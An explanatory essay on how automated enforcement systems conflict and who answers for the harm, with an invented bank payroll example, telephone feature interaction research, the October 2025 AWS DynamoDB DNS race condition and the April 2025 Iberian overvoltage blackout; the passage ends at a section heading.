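# When Automated Enforcement Systems Conflict, and Who Answers for the Result

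## How automated enforcers come into conflict and why blame is hard to place

In automated enforcement, technical systems uphold rules and limits on their own. A circuit breaker cuts the current when a wire carries too much. A bank's software freezes a card after an odd purchase, and an email filter removes a message that matches a known scam. Each of these is an *enforcement response*, an automatic action that blocks, disconnects, removes, halts or reverses something to uphold a rule or limit. An *enforcer* is any subsystem that can take such actions without asking a person first. It may contain a large AI model or, as in the simplest circuit breakers, a strip of metal that bends when it gets hot.

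A single enforcer is fairly easy to reason about. When several act on the same account, machine or network and nobody planned how they would fit together, each can work exactly as its designers intended while the joint result does harm. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* describes a hazard analysis method based partly on the idea that accidents can come from unsafe interactions of components, "none of which may have failed". Blame is hard to place after such an accident because every party can say that its own part worked.

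### Four kinds of conflict

A *direct conflict* arises when two enforcers issue incompatible commands for the same target. For example, an anti-theft rule locks a shop's back door at closing time, then a smoke sensor trips and a fire rule commands it to open.

In an *indirect conflict*, the enforcers act on different targets but change a shared quantity or state in ways that defeat each other. For example, a room with a gas heater might have two rules. One shuts the air vents when the temperature falls below 18 degrees, and the other cuts the heater when carbon dioxide passes a limit. On a cold day the vents shut, carbon dioxide builds up, the heater goes off and the room gets colder, which keeps the vents shut. Because the rules have different targets, a person comparing them on paper could easily miss the conflict.

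A *stale authorisation* is permission to act that was valid when a system checked it but is no longer valid when the action takes effect. Suppose a phone company's software finds an unpaid bill at midnight and schedules a disconnection for nine in the morning. The customer pays at eight, but the software still disconnects the line at nine.

A *coverage gap* is a situation that no enforcer handles because people switched off or restricted each one, relying on another. For example, an office burglar alarm ignores movement between six and eight in the evening, when the cleaners are in, because whoever set it assumed the door locks would keep strangers out. The locks stay open for the same two hours because whoever set them assumed the alarm would cover the inside.

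The Überlingen mid-air collision of 2002 involved a direct conflict, and the Iberian blackout of April 2025 involved an indirect one. The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025 involved a stale authorisation, and the fatal Uber test vehicle crash of 2018 involved a coverage gap. Mobile network engineers use similar categories. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) separates direct from indirect conflicts and adds "implicit" ones, which come from undeclared dependencies such as a shared queue or the timing of control loops.

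### One account, two rules

Timing can affect the outcome when automated enforcers conflict, as an invented example shows. Thieves have tried to get into a small company's bank account on payday. The bank's fraud monitor runs every six minutes, starting at 11:00, and freezes any account with a risk score above 80. The company's account scores 91. A payroll rule also runs every six minutes, and it lifts any freeze on an account that owes wages that day. A third program makes a single attempt to pay the wages, at 11:57. Whether the wages are paid depends on the minute at which the payroll rule starts.

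| | Payroll rule starts at 11:02 | Payroll rule starts at 11:05 |
|---|---|---|
| Last freeze before the payment | 11:54 | 11:54 |
| Last unfreeze before the payment | 11:56 | 11:53 |
| Account at 11:57 | open | frozen |
| Wages | paid | not paid |
| Minutes open in every six | 4 | 1 |

An engineer may have picked that start time years earlier for no particular reason. Neither timetable is safe. The one that pays the staff also leaves the account open for four minutes in every six, which is long enough for a thief with the password to empty it. Unequal intervals make the pattern harder to spot. If the monitor ran every five minutes and the payroll rule every seven, both on the minute, they would coincide once every 35 minutes, and the state of the account for the next five minutes would depend on which message reached the server first.

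Suppose the wage payment fails and an auditor pulls the *decision records*, the logs of what data each enforcer received, which rule it applied, what it did and under whose authority. The payroll entry for 11:53 shows that wages were due and the account was frozen, so the payroll system lifted the freeze. The fraud entry for 11:54 shows a score of 91 against a limit of 80, so the fraud system froze the account again. Both entries are correct. The fault lies in how the two actions combine, which neither log has a field to record.

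Small changes to the same example produce other conflicts. In the timetable that pays the wages, the payment program might check the account at 11:57 but not move the money until 12:01. The monitor freezes the account again at 12:00, so the money leaves on a stale authorisation. Each team might also try to stop the account switching back and forth on its own. The fraud team exempts accounts on the payroll list, and the payroll team exempts accounts under fraud review. Neither program then acts on an account that is on both lists, and this coverage gap leaves the account in whatever state the last action put it.

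The bank lacks a *precedence rule*, a rule set in advance for which enforcer prevails when their orders differ. Such a rule could give the freeze priority except for payments to people on last month's payroll. It would fit in one sentence, but whoever writes it must know that both programs exist and have authority over both teams.

The number of cases to check grows quickly as enforcers are added. Ten enforcers form 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs, but because each can be on or off, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. Testing every pair can miss a fault that occurs only when three are on at once. Twenty enforcers form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. These counts leave out order, which decided the payroll case. Ten enforcers that each act once can act in 3,628,800 different sequences.

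### The feature interaction problem

The engineering study of such conflicts began with telephones. Computer-controlled switches arrived in the 1960s and made it possible to offer customers optional *features* on top of the basic call (Zave, 1999, *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*). A *feature interaction* occurs when one feature modifies or influences another. Some interactions help the customer, but not all do. *Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems* (Turner and Magill, 2013) gives a simple example in which a subscriber has both call waiting and call forwarding on busy, and a second call arrives while she is on the phone. Call waiting would let her take the call, but call forwarding would send it elsewhere.

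Zave (1995), in *Secrets of Call Forwarding*, describes a harder case. A parent blocks calls from the home phone to a certain number. The child's friend then forwards the friend's phone to that number, and the child calls the friend. Read literally, the block does not apply, because the child dialled a number that nobody had blocked. Experts had not settled whether the call should go through, and Zave suspected that this and similar questions had no right answers as posed. She instead asked what human situation the feature serves. If parents block a number because they distrust whoever answers it, the switch should stop any call whose route includes that number. If they only fear the bill, the call can go through, since the friend's parents pay for the forwarded leg. Zave thought responsible parents would want the stricter version. The right outcome depends on why the parents blocked the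 number, which a list of blocked numbers does not record.

A problem similar to the payroll one occurs in telephone systems. Zave describes a "Call ASAP" feature that waits until busy phones are free, calls both parties and tries again shortly afterwards if anything fails. If Alice and Bob each turn it on to reach the other, both copies act at about the same moment and fail, then wait the same short time and fail again, even though both phones are idle between attempts.

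Braithwaite and Atlee (1994), in *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*, wrote that engineers had implemented thousands of features and that people could no longer compare the combinations effectively. One remedy is to rank the features. Zimmer and Atlee (2005), in *Categorizing and Prioritizing Telephony Features*, sorted 35 features by purpose into twelve categories and then ranked the categories. This reduces the comparisons from 595 pairs of features to 66 pairs of categories, plus any conflicts within each category. Their ranking applies blocking only after the system has translated nicknames and speed-dial codes into real numbers, so that a blocked number cannot get through under an alias. They called this early work and did not claim that it applied to other fields.

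Zave had already objected to priority lists in general. A list can settle which features are active, but it cannot express that a block should apply to the number a call is forwarded to as well as the number dialled, which the parent's case requires. Cameron and Velthuijsen (1993), in *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems*, divided the available methods into avoidance, detection and resolution and judged all of them partial. There was also a commercial obstacle. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2003), in *Hybrid solutions to the feature interaction problem*, assumed a market in which rival firms build the features and cannot or will not exchange information.

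The problem remains even though the old switches are gone. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (2026), a survey of automation in mobile networks, finds that three lines of research share the same main idea of conflict but use different vocabularies. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) treats detecting conflicts as necessary but not sufficient, and lists who should prevail among the open research challenges.

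### Causing, explaining and paying

Asking who is responsible for the unpaid wages could mean asking who caused the failure, who must explain it, or who must pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often conflate responsibility with liability, which is the duty to pay. It cites writers such as the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum who focus on answerability instead.

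In the bank case, the questions of who caused the failure, who can explain it and who must pay for it have different answers. The 11:54 freeze and the choice of 11:05 as a start time both caused the failure, in the sense that the wages would have gone out if either had been different. The fraud team can explain its freeze and the payroll team its rule, but neither can explain the outcome. The bank might still owe the company money under its contract even if no employee did anything wrong. An *accountability gap* exists when nobody can make any person or organisation explain, repair or pay for a harm, though someone arguably should have to.

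Three ideas from philosophy and social science describe how such gaps come about. The oldest is the *problem of many hands*. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observed that because many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Software gives people further excuses: developers can call bugs unavoidable, operators can blame the computer, and vendors can disclaim liability for programs they own.

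In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) holds people responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects the excuse that someone else would have done it, because if it excuses one person, it excuses each of the others in turn. Ignorance is no excuse when it is negligent, and an executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were probable. By this standard, a bank manager who lets two programs control the same freeze should expect them to conflict one day, even if nobody could have predicted that it would happen at 11:54. Thompson concedes, though, that the harm in a large disaster can exceed what one could fairly blame on all the individuals combined.

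The *responsibility gap* has a different source, which is machines that learn. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the traditional division, in which the operator answers for a machine that works as specified and the manufacturer answers for one that does not. Learning machines upset this division because they change their own behaviour after leaving the factory. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own settings to the building's traffic. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control over the machine to be responsible for what it does.

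The payroll failure looks much the same from outside, but neither program learns, and anyone with both timetables could have predicted the result, though nobody had both. If the programs had learned, even someone with both timetables could not have predicted it. In either case, who pays is a separate question. Matthias points out that when an accident is no particular person's fault, society blames no one and spreads the cost, for instance through taxes and insurance.

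Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a situation in which a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure. This protects the system's reputation, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Her first case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error. However, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and the auxiliary tank from which operators had to infer it stayed full throughout. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that the attention to those actions hid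 the role of the designers, managers and regulators who had set the conditions.

An article on AIhub, a website about AI, applies the idea even before anything goes wrong. People near an automated system continually correct it, and the system gets credit for being reliable. At the bank, this might be a clerk who rings the fraud desk every payday to have the freeze lifted. Nobody records the calls, so the conflict between the two rules goes unnoticed until the clerk is away.

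### Assigning duties beforehand

Some philosophers think the gaps are less fundamental than they look. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) reply that Thompson and others are too quick to claim a shortfall "in principle", and that such claims stem mainly from method. Thompson himself shifts attention from the accident to the design of the organisation. He proposes "prospective design responsibility", in which particular people are named in advance to watch how the parts fit together and to change a defective arrangement or recommend changes. If they neglect that job, it is clear whom to blame, however many people contributed to the disaster. On this view, many accountability gaps exist because nobody assigned a duty, and machines are not a special cause of them. Matthias partly allows for this in a footnote, where he says the lift's maker might be responsible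 for selling such lifts without adequate warning of the dangers.

The argument seems right for the bank, which could have named one owner for the freeze status of accounts, given that person both logs, and required a precedence rule before either program went live. The argument is weaker if the appointment is only a title, because an overseer without power or information would take the blame for failures they could not prevent. Thompson asks that overseers be both independent and knowledgeable, but he admits that these requirements are in tension, since inside knowledge often comes from friendships with the people under review.

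Accidents can also still happen when a system has a named overseer. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled (with no slack between the parts), even where robust accountability procedures exist. Hidden interactions can form feedback loops that operators cannot observe directly and may not know about.

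Oversight is harder to arrange when the programs come from different companies. Both programs in the example belong to one bank, so somebody senior enough could have appointed the overseer. When the fraud monitor comes from one company and the payroll rule from another, no manager has authority over both, so a contract or a law has to assign the duty.

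## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to more than a million customers. Late on 19 October 2025 its services in Northern Virginia began to fail, and InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* reports that some customers had trouble for up to 15 hours. Reuters' *Factbox-Amazon cloud outage* (2025) called it the largest internet disruption since the CrowdStrike malfunction of 2024, which hit hospitals, banks and airports. In Britain the outage affected the Home Office and the tax authority, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament's *Amazon Web Services* (2025).

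AWS ran all the programs involved, so nobody needed a contract or a law to decide who should check that they worked together. The programs still conflicted, once around midnight and again the next morning. All times are US Pacific, as in AWS's account.

### The Planner, the Enactors and the clean-up

The outage began in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses that machines connect to. A program that can't get an address for a service cannot connect to it, even if the service is running normally. The failed lookups were for DynamoDB, a database that customers use directly and many other AWS services rely on.

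DynamoDB receives its traffic through hundreds of load balancers in each region, which spread requests over many servers. The set of load balancers changes constantly as AWS adds capacity or hardware fails, so software keeps the DNS records up to date. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the *Planner* monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan listing which ones should receive traffic and how much. Three *Enactors*, each in a separate group of data centres, independently apply the plans to DNS, so that a local failure cannot stop the updates.

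When an Enactor finishes applying a plan, it runs a clean-up that deletes plans much older than that one. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explained in a conference talk that every update builds a complete new set of records, and the team worried about eventually running out of them (automatic transcript published by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*). The clean-up is therefore an enforcer that keeps the number of records down, while the Enactor enforces the rule that the newest plan should be live.

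Howard also described a lock that lets only one Enactor at a time change a given endpoint (a name under which customers reach DynamoDB). The lock is a DNS record containing the holder's name and an expiry time. Each batch of changes starts by deleting and recreating that record, and the whole batch fails if the record differs from what the Enactor expected. An Enactor that cannot get the lock waits and tries again.

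### How the addresses disappeared

Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in place, then works through the endpoints without checking again. This normally takes little time, but on 19 October one Enactor, here called A, failed to get the lock several times in a row and fell behind. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applied one of them to every endpoint.

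At about the time B began its clean-up, A finally reached the main regional endpoint and replaced B's new plan with its own old one. A's check had been correct when made but was now badly out of date. At 11:48 PM, B's clean-up deleted A's plan because of its age, even though that plan was live again, which left DynamoDB's regional name with no addresses.

The table shows the same sequence for one endpoint, with invented plan numbers and an assumed rule that clean-up deletes every plan more than 20 versions older than the one just applied.

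| Step | Live plan if A checks only at the start | Live plan if every write includes a version check |
|---|---|---|
| A confirms that plan 110 is newer than plan 109 | 109 | 109 |
| A waits for the lock while the Planner writes plans 111 to 145 | 109 | 109 |
| B applies plan 145 | 145 | 145 |
| A gets the lock and tries to write plan 110 | 110 | 145 (write refused) |
| B's clean-up deletes all plans below 125 | none | 145 |

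One way to get the result in the right-hand column is to use a *fencing token*, a number that rises with each new plan. The system that stores the live plan rejects any write with a lower number than the highest it has accepted, so A's old plan can't overwrite a newer one, however late it arrives.

*Compare-and-set* achieves the same result with a conditional write. A reads the live version, 109, and later tries to write plan 110 on the condition that the live version is still 109. By then it is 145, so the write fails. A reads the version again and drops plan 110 because it is too old. The comparison and the write must happen as one indivisible step, or a newer plan could go live between them.

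DynamoDB's lock already used compare-and-set, but it checked only which Enactor was writing, not whether the plan was current. Enactor A held the lock validly when it wrote the old plan. In principle, A's write would have failed if the same batch had also deleted and recreated a second record containing the live plan's version number.

A check on the deletion would also have prevented the outage. Howard said the team had considered that an Enactor might briefly restore an older plan, and had accepted this because the next update would correct it. They had not imagined a plan so old that clean-up would delete it. If clean-up had been blocked from deleting the live plan, DynamoDB would have run briefly on an outdated list of load balancers, a much smaller problem than having no list. This check has to happen at the moment of deletion, for the same reason that A's check had to happen at the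 moment of writing.

Ordinary testing is bad at finding such faults. Howard said a test might run a million times without producing the order of events that triggers the fault. A model checker instead goes through every order of events that a simplified description of the system allows. Younas (2025) used a model checker called Spin to reproduce a simplified version of the race, based on AWS's summary and a few assumptions, and *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) built on that work in another modelling language. AWS's own model, made after the outage, showed that the original design had been correct but that the code had come to differ from it in small details over time. Howard concluded that having the model from the beginning would not necessarily have helped.

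### Why the automation could not repair itself

The Enactors continually check for new plans, so the next plan should have restored the addresses quickly, but a safety feature prevented this. To let operators undo a bad update, every update also had to save the current live plan in a separate rollback record, and the two changes had to succeed or fail together. Because the live plan had been deleted, there was nothing to save, and the code could not handle that case. Every later update therefore failed. Having three Enactors protected DynamoDB against the loss of one machine, but not against a fault that stopped all three in the same way.

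Operators therefore had to step in, but many of their repair tools also depended on a working Enactor. Hundreds of alarms went off, and the one that pointed directly at the cause got lost among the others. According to AWS, engineers had traced the problem to DynamoDB's DNS records by 12:38 AM, repaired key internal tools by 1:15 AM and restored all the records by 2:25 AM.

### The health checks that removed working machines

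The outage continued after DynamoDB recovered, because the failure had left a backlog in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical machine, which lapses unless the software checks in every few minutes. Leases are a common defence against stale authorisation because they expire on their own. But the check-ins needed DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring all night. At 2:25 AM the software began to re-establish them, but there were so many that they timed out again before it could finish. Engineers had to restrict incoming work and restart some of the management machines, and all the leases were back by 5:28 AM. New servers could then start again, but another backlog delayed their network settings.

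That delay caused the second conflict. AWS's Network Load Balancer has a health checker that takes a node out of DNS when it fails a test and restores it when it passes. The checker was bringing new servers into service before their network settings had fully arrived. Some checks failed even though the nodes and the servers behind them were healthy. The same nodes might pass the next check, so working nodes kept dropping out of DNS and coming back.

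AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. By then the alternating results were adding load to the health checker, which slowed down and triggered another automatic action, a failover that removes a whole zone (a separate group of data centres) from a load balancer's DNS. Customers saw connection errors wherever the remaining capacity was too small for their traffic. Removing nodes and removing zones are both sensible responses to broken equipment, but here the equipment was fine, and the two actions conflicted indirectly by using up the same spare capacity.

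At 9:36 AM engineers switched off automatic failover, which brought all the healthy nodes back and ended the errors. They turned it on again at 2:09 PM. AWS accepted four and a half hours without automatic failover, during which a person would presumably have had to redirect traffic if a zone had really failed.

Other automatic actions did damage because replacement servers were scarce. From 7:04 AM, failed health checks led to the shutdown of servers behind Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, while EC2 was still having trouble launching new ones. Redshift, a data analysis service, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. Because no new machines were available, some customers' databases got stuck partway through the replacement, and AWS did not restore the last of them until 4:05 AM on 21 October.

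### The announced fixes and the redesign

AWS announced a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a zone failover. This is a *rate limit on enforcement*, a cap on how much an enforcer may remove, block or disconnect in a given time.

Suppose an application has 30 nodes, ten in each of three zones, and needs 18 of them to carry its traffic. If mistaken health checks remove one zone, 20 nodes remain and customers notice nothing. If they remove two, ten remain and the application fails, even though all 30 nodes work. A cap of ten removals an hour would prevent the loss of the second zone.

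If two zones really had failed, the cap would have left ten dead nodes in service. That would have done little harm here, because the ten good nodes could not have carried the traffic on their own. It would do more harm to an application that needed only eight nodes, because that application would have worked normally with both dead zones removed. The right cap therefore depends on the application's spare capacity. AWS gave no figure for its own cap.

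AWS also switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, because the same automation ran in every region and could have failed in any of them. This froze the DNS records, which was tolerable because DynamoDB adds capacity well before it needs it. According to Howard, the team had fixed the race condition and validated the fix by 22 October, and had it running in all regions by 28 October. AWS promised in its summary to add extra protection against applying incorrect plans, but neither the summary nor the talk explains what the corrected code checks.

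In a larger redesign that will take longer, AWS is dividing DynamoDB into isolated *cells*, each with its own DNS name and DNS management system, so that one bad update cannot take down a whole region. Howard said this had always been the plan. The redesign depends on customers updating the software they use to connect.

Howard also discussed a slow lane for routine changes and a fast lane for emergencies. Most new plans came from changes that could have waited, such as added capacity. With fewer plans, the race condition would never have surfaced. But a fast lane that engineers seldom use might not work when they need it, and Howard presented the choice as undecided.

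### Who explained the failure and who paid

The failure was much easier to explain because everything was in one company. AWS commits to publishing a summary after any event with broad and significant customer impact, and it published this one within days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* criticized the summary for omitting key details, such as why one Enactor had slowed down and whether this had happened before. In his talk, Howard partly explained the slowdown by describing the Enactor's repeated failures to get the lock, but he did not say why the same Enactor kept failing or mention any earlier occurrences.

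Even with access to all the evidence, the team struggled to line up the timing across megabytes of logs from three systems. Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, helped narrow down the sequence. The first failure it found came more than half a minute after the outage began, so that failure was an effect of the fault, and people still had to find the cause.

Customers could recover very little. AWS's *Amazon DynamoDB Service Level Agreement* (2025) sets a standard target of 99.99% monthly uptime and offers *service credits*, or deductions from future bills, when the service falls short. The credit is a share of what the customer paid for DynamoDB in the affected region that month.

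| Monthly uptime (standard terms) | Credit |
|---|---|
| 99.0% to just under 99.99% | 10% |
| 95.0% to just under 99.0% | 25% |
| Below 95.0% | 100% |

DynamoDB's errors lasted from 11:48 PM to 2:40 AM, or 172 of October's 44,640 minutes. Even if every request had failed during that time, uptime for the month would have been about 99.6%, and the credit would have been 10%. A shop that spent $500 on DynamoDB that month could expect $50 off a later bill, regardless of how many sales it had lost.

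A DNS failure may not count as unavailability under the agreement, which measures availability by requests that return one of two server error codes. A request that never finds an address returns no code. Customers must also submit logs of the errors to claim a credit. AWS may grant credits at its discretion when something outside the formula affects availability, so it could have granted them even if a strict reading ruled them out.

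Credits are the customer's only remedy unless another agreement provides otherwise. The version of the general customer agreement published by AWS (2026) excludes liability for lost profits and for unavailability beyond the credits, and caps most other liability at the fees paid for the service in the previous 12 months. According to its *Recent changes* page, AWS revised the liability section on 9 September 2025, about six weeks before the outage, to add references to limits set by applicable law. EU product liability law would not help a company recover lost sales either.

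The law firm Nixon Peabody (2025), in *Conducting a health check on cloud based supplier agreements*, advises customers to ensure that credits are not their only remedy. This is good advice for customers with bargaining power, but Coyer and Alafriz (2025) report in *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* that smaller firms have little chance of negotiating better terms. Claims Journal (2025) expected significant losses and suggested that customers look to their insurers, but Coyer and Alafriz note that cyber insurance often has a waiting period that limits what customers recover. No lawsuit over the outage appears to have been reported.

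It is debatable whether this amounts to an accountability gap. AWS explained the failure and repaired the fault, and its customers had agreed in advance to bear most of the loss. The case for a gap is stronger for small firms that could not negotiate the terms, and for people who used the affected apps but had no contract with AWS.

Financial regulators have gained more power over AWS since the outage, but those powers do not include compensation for customers. Computer Weekly reported that during the outage Meg Hillier, chair of the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee, wrote to ask why the government had not yet designated AWS a "critical third party". The rules for critical third parties had been in force since January 2025, but Vixio's *MPs Press UK Treasury On Delays To Critical Third Parties Regime* explains that they apply only to companies the Treasury has designated, and it had not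 designated any.

In November 2025, European Union regulators named AWS among 19 critical technology providers for the finance industry, which they can now supervise directly, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). Britain followed in July 2026, designating AWS and three other companies. UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says that regulators will be able to gather information, assess resilience and make rules for these companies. It does not mention the outage, so Britain might have designated the companies even without it. The powers cover only services to the financial sector, and FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* adds that banks and other regulated firms remain responsible for managing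 their own suppliers.

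## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Amazon had owned every program involved in its outage, whereas the equipment that disconnected in Spain belonged to many power companies and to some households with solar panels. Much of this equipment switched off to protect itself from high voltage, and each disconnection raised the voltage for the equipment still connected.

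The fullest investigation came from a panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's 472-page report, describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first ever caused by overvoltage.

### Frequency, voltage and reactive power

Europe's grid runs on alternating current at 50 cycles a second. This frequency is nearly the same across a connected grid, and it falls when people use more power than the generators supply. Voltage varies from place to place, but on Spain's main transmission lines it should be around 400 kilovolts (kV).

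Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, energy that moves back and forth between the lines and the connected equipment in every cycle without doing net work. A surplus of reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A lightly loaded line produces reactive power and a heavily loaded one absorbs it, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows. Power stations can absorb the surplus, and operators can also connect *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb it, when the voltage is high.

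Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, as the rules then required. Suppose a solar farm producing 100 megawatts (MW) absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If it cuts its output to 50 MW, it follows the rule by absorbing only ten, whatever the voltage. The other ten units stay on the grid and raise the voltage, and the lines from the farm carry less power, which raises it further.

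Conventional power stations were supposed to do more, but the panel found that several large ones reached the required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time. The rules did not specify how the stations should respond to fast changes, and the stations faced no penalty for falling short.

### Damping the oscillations

Power on the grid oscillated twice in the half hour before the collapse. From 12:03 to 12:08 it swung about 0.63 times a second, mainly in Spain and Portugal. The panel traced this to the power electronics of generating plants in one area of southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22 it swung more slowly, about once every five seconds, between distant parts of the continental grid.

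Operators in Spain and France reduced the flow between the two countries, switched on extra lines and set a direct-current link to carry a fixed amount of power. These steps followed a shared protocol, according to *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier factual findings. The oscillations died down. But the lines now carried less power, so the voltage rose, though it stayed within the permitted range.

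The shunt reactors could have absorbed some of the surplus. However, the voltage had also dipped during the oscillations, and operators had disconnected some reactors to raise it. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to decide on each reconnection and carry it out by hand, and there turned out not to be enough time. Voltages had settled below 420 kV by then, so the situation did not look like an emergency.

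People made these decisions, so this part of the accident was not a conflict between automated enforcement systems. But the decisions left the grid much closer to the point where its automatic protection would act.

The fixed setting on the link to France may have caused a problem of its own. When Spain and Portugal ran short of power a few minutes later, the link kept exporting to France until it failed, the last connection to do so. But Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, maintained in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that the setting had not deprived Spain of any European support.

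### The cascade

From 12:32:00 voltages rose at many points on the grid. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW and so absorbed less reactive power. Smaller wind and solar units cut back or disconnected for unknown reasons, removing another 208 MW. Net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems switched off at high voltage and their owners began drawing power from the grid. Larger disconnections followed.

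| Time | What happened | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection disconnects a transformer near Granada | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
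| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France fails | |

The three large losses totaled 2,010 MW. Another 525 MW from small units and local networks brought the total to about 2.5 gigawatts in 78 seconds. Every plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and more plants disconnected. The protection devices conflicted indirectly, through the voltage they shared. Each one protected its own equipment from high voltage by disconnecting it, which raised the voltage for the others.

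Losing so much generation also made the frequency fall. Grids respond to falling frequency with *load shedding*, which automatically cuts off groups of customers so that the remaining generators can supply everyone else. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that load shedding began as the frequency dropped towards 48 hertz. The panel found that it worked as designed in both countries. But it was designed for a shortage of power, and high voltage had caused this shortage. Cutting off customers could reduce the shortage but could not stop overvoltage protection from disconnecting more generators.

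Load shedding has a further weakness on a grid with a lot of rooftop solar. Disconnecting a neighbourhood can also remove its solar generation when the grid is short of power. The panel recommended preventing load shedding from disconnecting lines that are sending power back to the grid.

*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's finding that the key problem was ineffective voltage control. It rejects some commentators' claims that the cause was too much renewable energy or too little *inertia*, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. It also quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronisation with the European grid even with significantly more inertia.

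Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its normal level for only 16 seconds, according to the final report's classification of the incident, reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN* (gruizlegal, 2026). European classification rules count high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so the overvoltage that brought down two countries' grids was not classified as a violation.

### Lawful and unlawful disconnections

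Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV lines between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV on occasion. Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. A plant with the 435 kV limit could therefore lawfully disconnect at 436 kV, 1 kV above the grid's own legal maximum. If Spain had kept to a 420 kV ceiling, there would have been at least 15 kV between the grid's maximum voltage and the limit above which plants could disconnect.

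Other plants broke the rules. The panel found that some had protection set to disconnect at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and some disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a short spike pass. Red Eléctrica says the disconnection that triggered the incident was incorrect for this reason.

Sorting individual disconnections into the two groups is difficult. The Granada transformer disconnected when the voltage at its connection to the 400 kV grid was 417.9 kV, below even the stricter European limit. But that reading does not show how high the voltage was on the generators' side of the transformer, and the panel found that voltage control in some of these local networks did not suit the wider grid. At Badajoz, Gouverneur gives last readings of between 429.9 and 434.0 kV, just under the limit. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports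 435.4 kV at one of the two substations, along with the panel's warning that the loss of generation might already have affected this figure. Whether a company broke the rules could therefore depend on a difference of about a kilovolt and on exactly when the voltage was measured.

Even a correct judgment of whether each plant followed the rules would not fully explain the cascade. Suppose plants A and B must stay connected up to 435 kV, and plant C up to 440 kV. A's owner has wrongly set its protection to disconnect it at 430 kV. B disconnects at 436 kV and C at 441 kV, which the rules allow. Each disconnection raises the voltage by 6 kV, so once the voltage reaches 430 kV, all three plants disconnect in turn.

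When the voltage reaches 430, A disconnects and the voltage rises to 436. B then disconnects, which raises it to 442, and C disconnects too. A's unlawful setting has led B and C to disconnect, both lawfully. If A's owner corrects the setting to 436, nothing happens at 430. But if the voltage reaches 436 for some other reason, A and B disconnect together, the voltage jumps to 448, and C disconnects as well, even though all three owners have complied.

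Punishing A's owner would be fair and would make the cascade less likely, but the rules would still permit a cascade. Somebody has to coordinate the settings by leaving a gap between the highest voltage the grid may reach and the lowest at which any plant may disconnect, and by choosing delays so that plants do not all disconnect at once. The protection has to stay on because high voltage damages equipment. A cap on total removals, like the one AWS announced, would be hard to apply. AWS could build the cap into its own software, but each power plant has its own protection device that acts on a local measurement, often without information about the other plants.

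### What would have prevented the collapse

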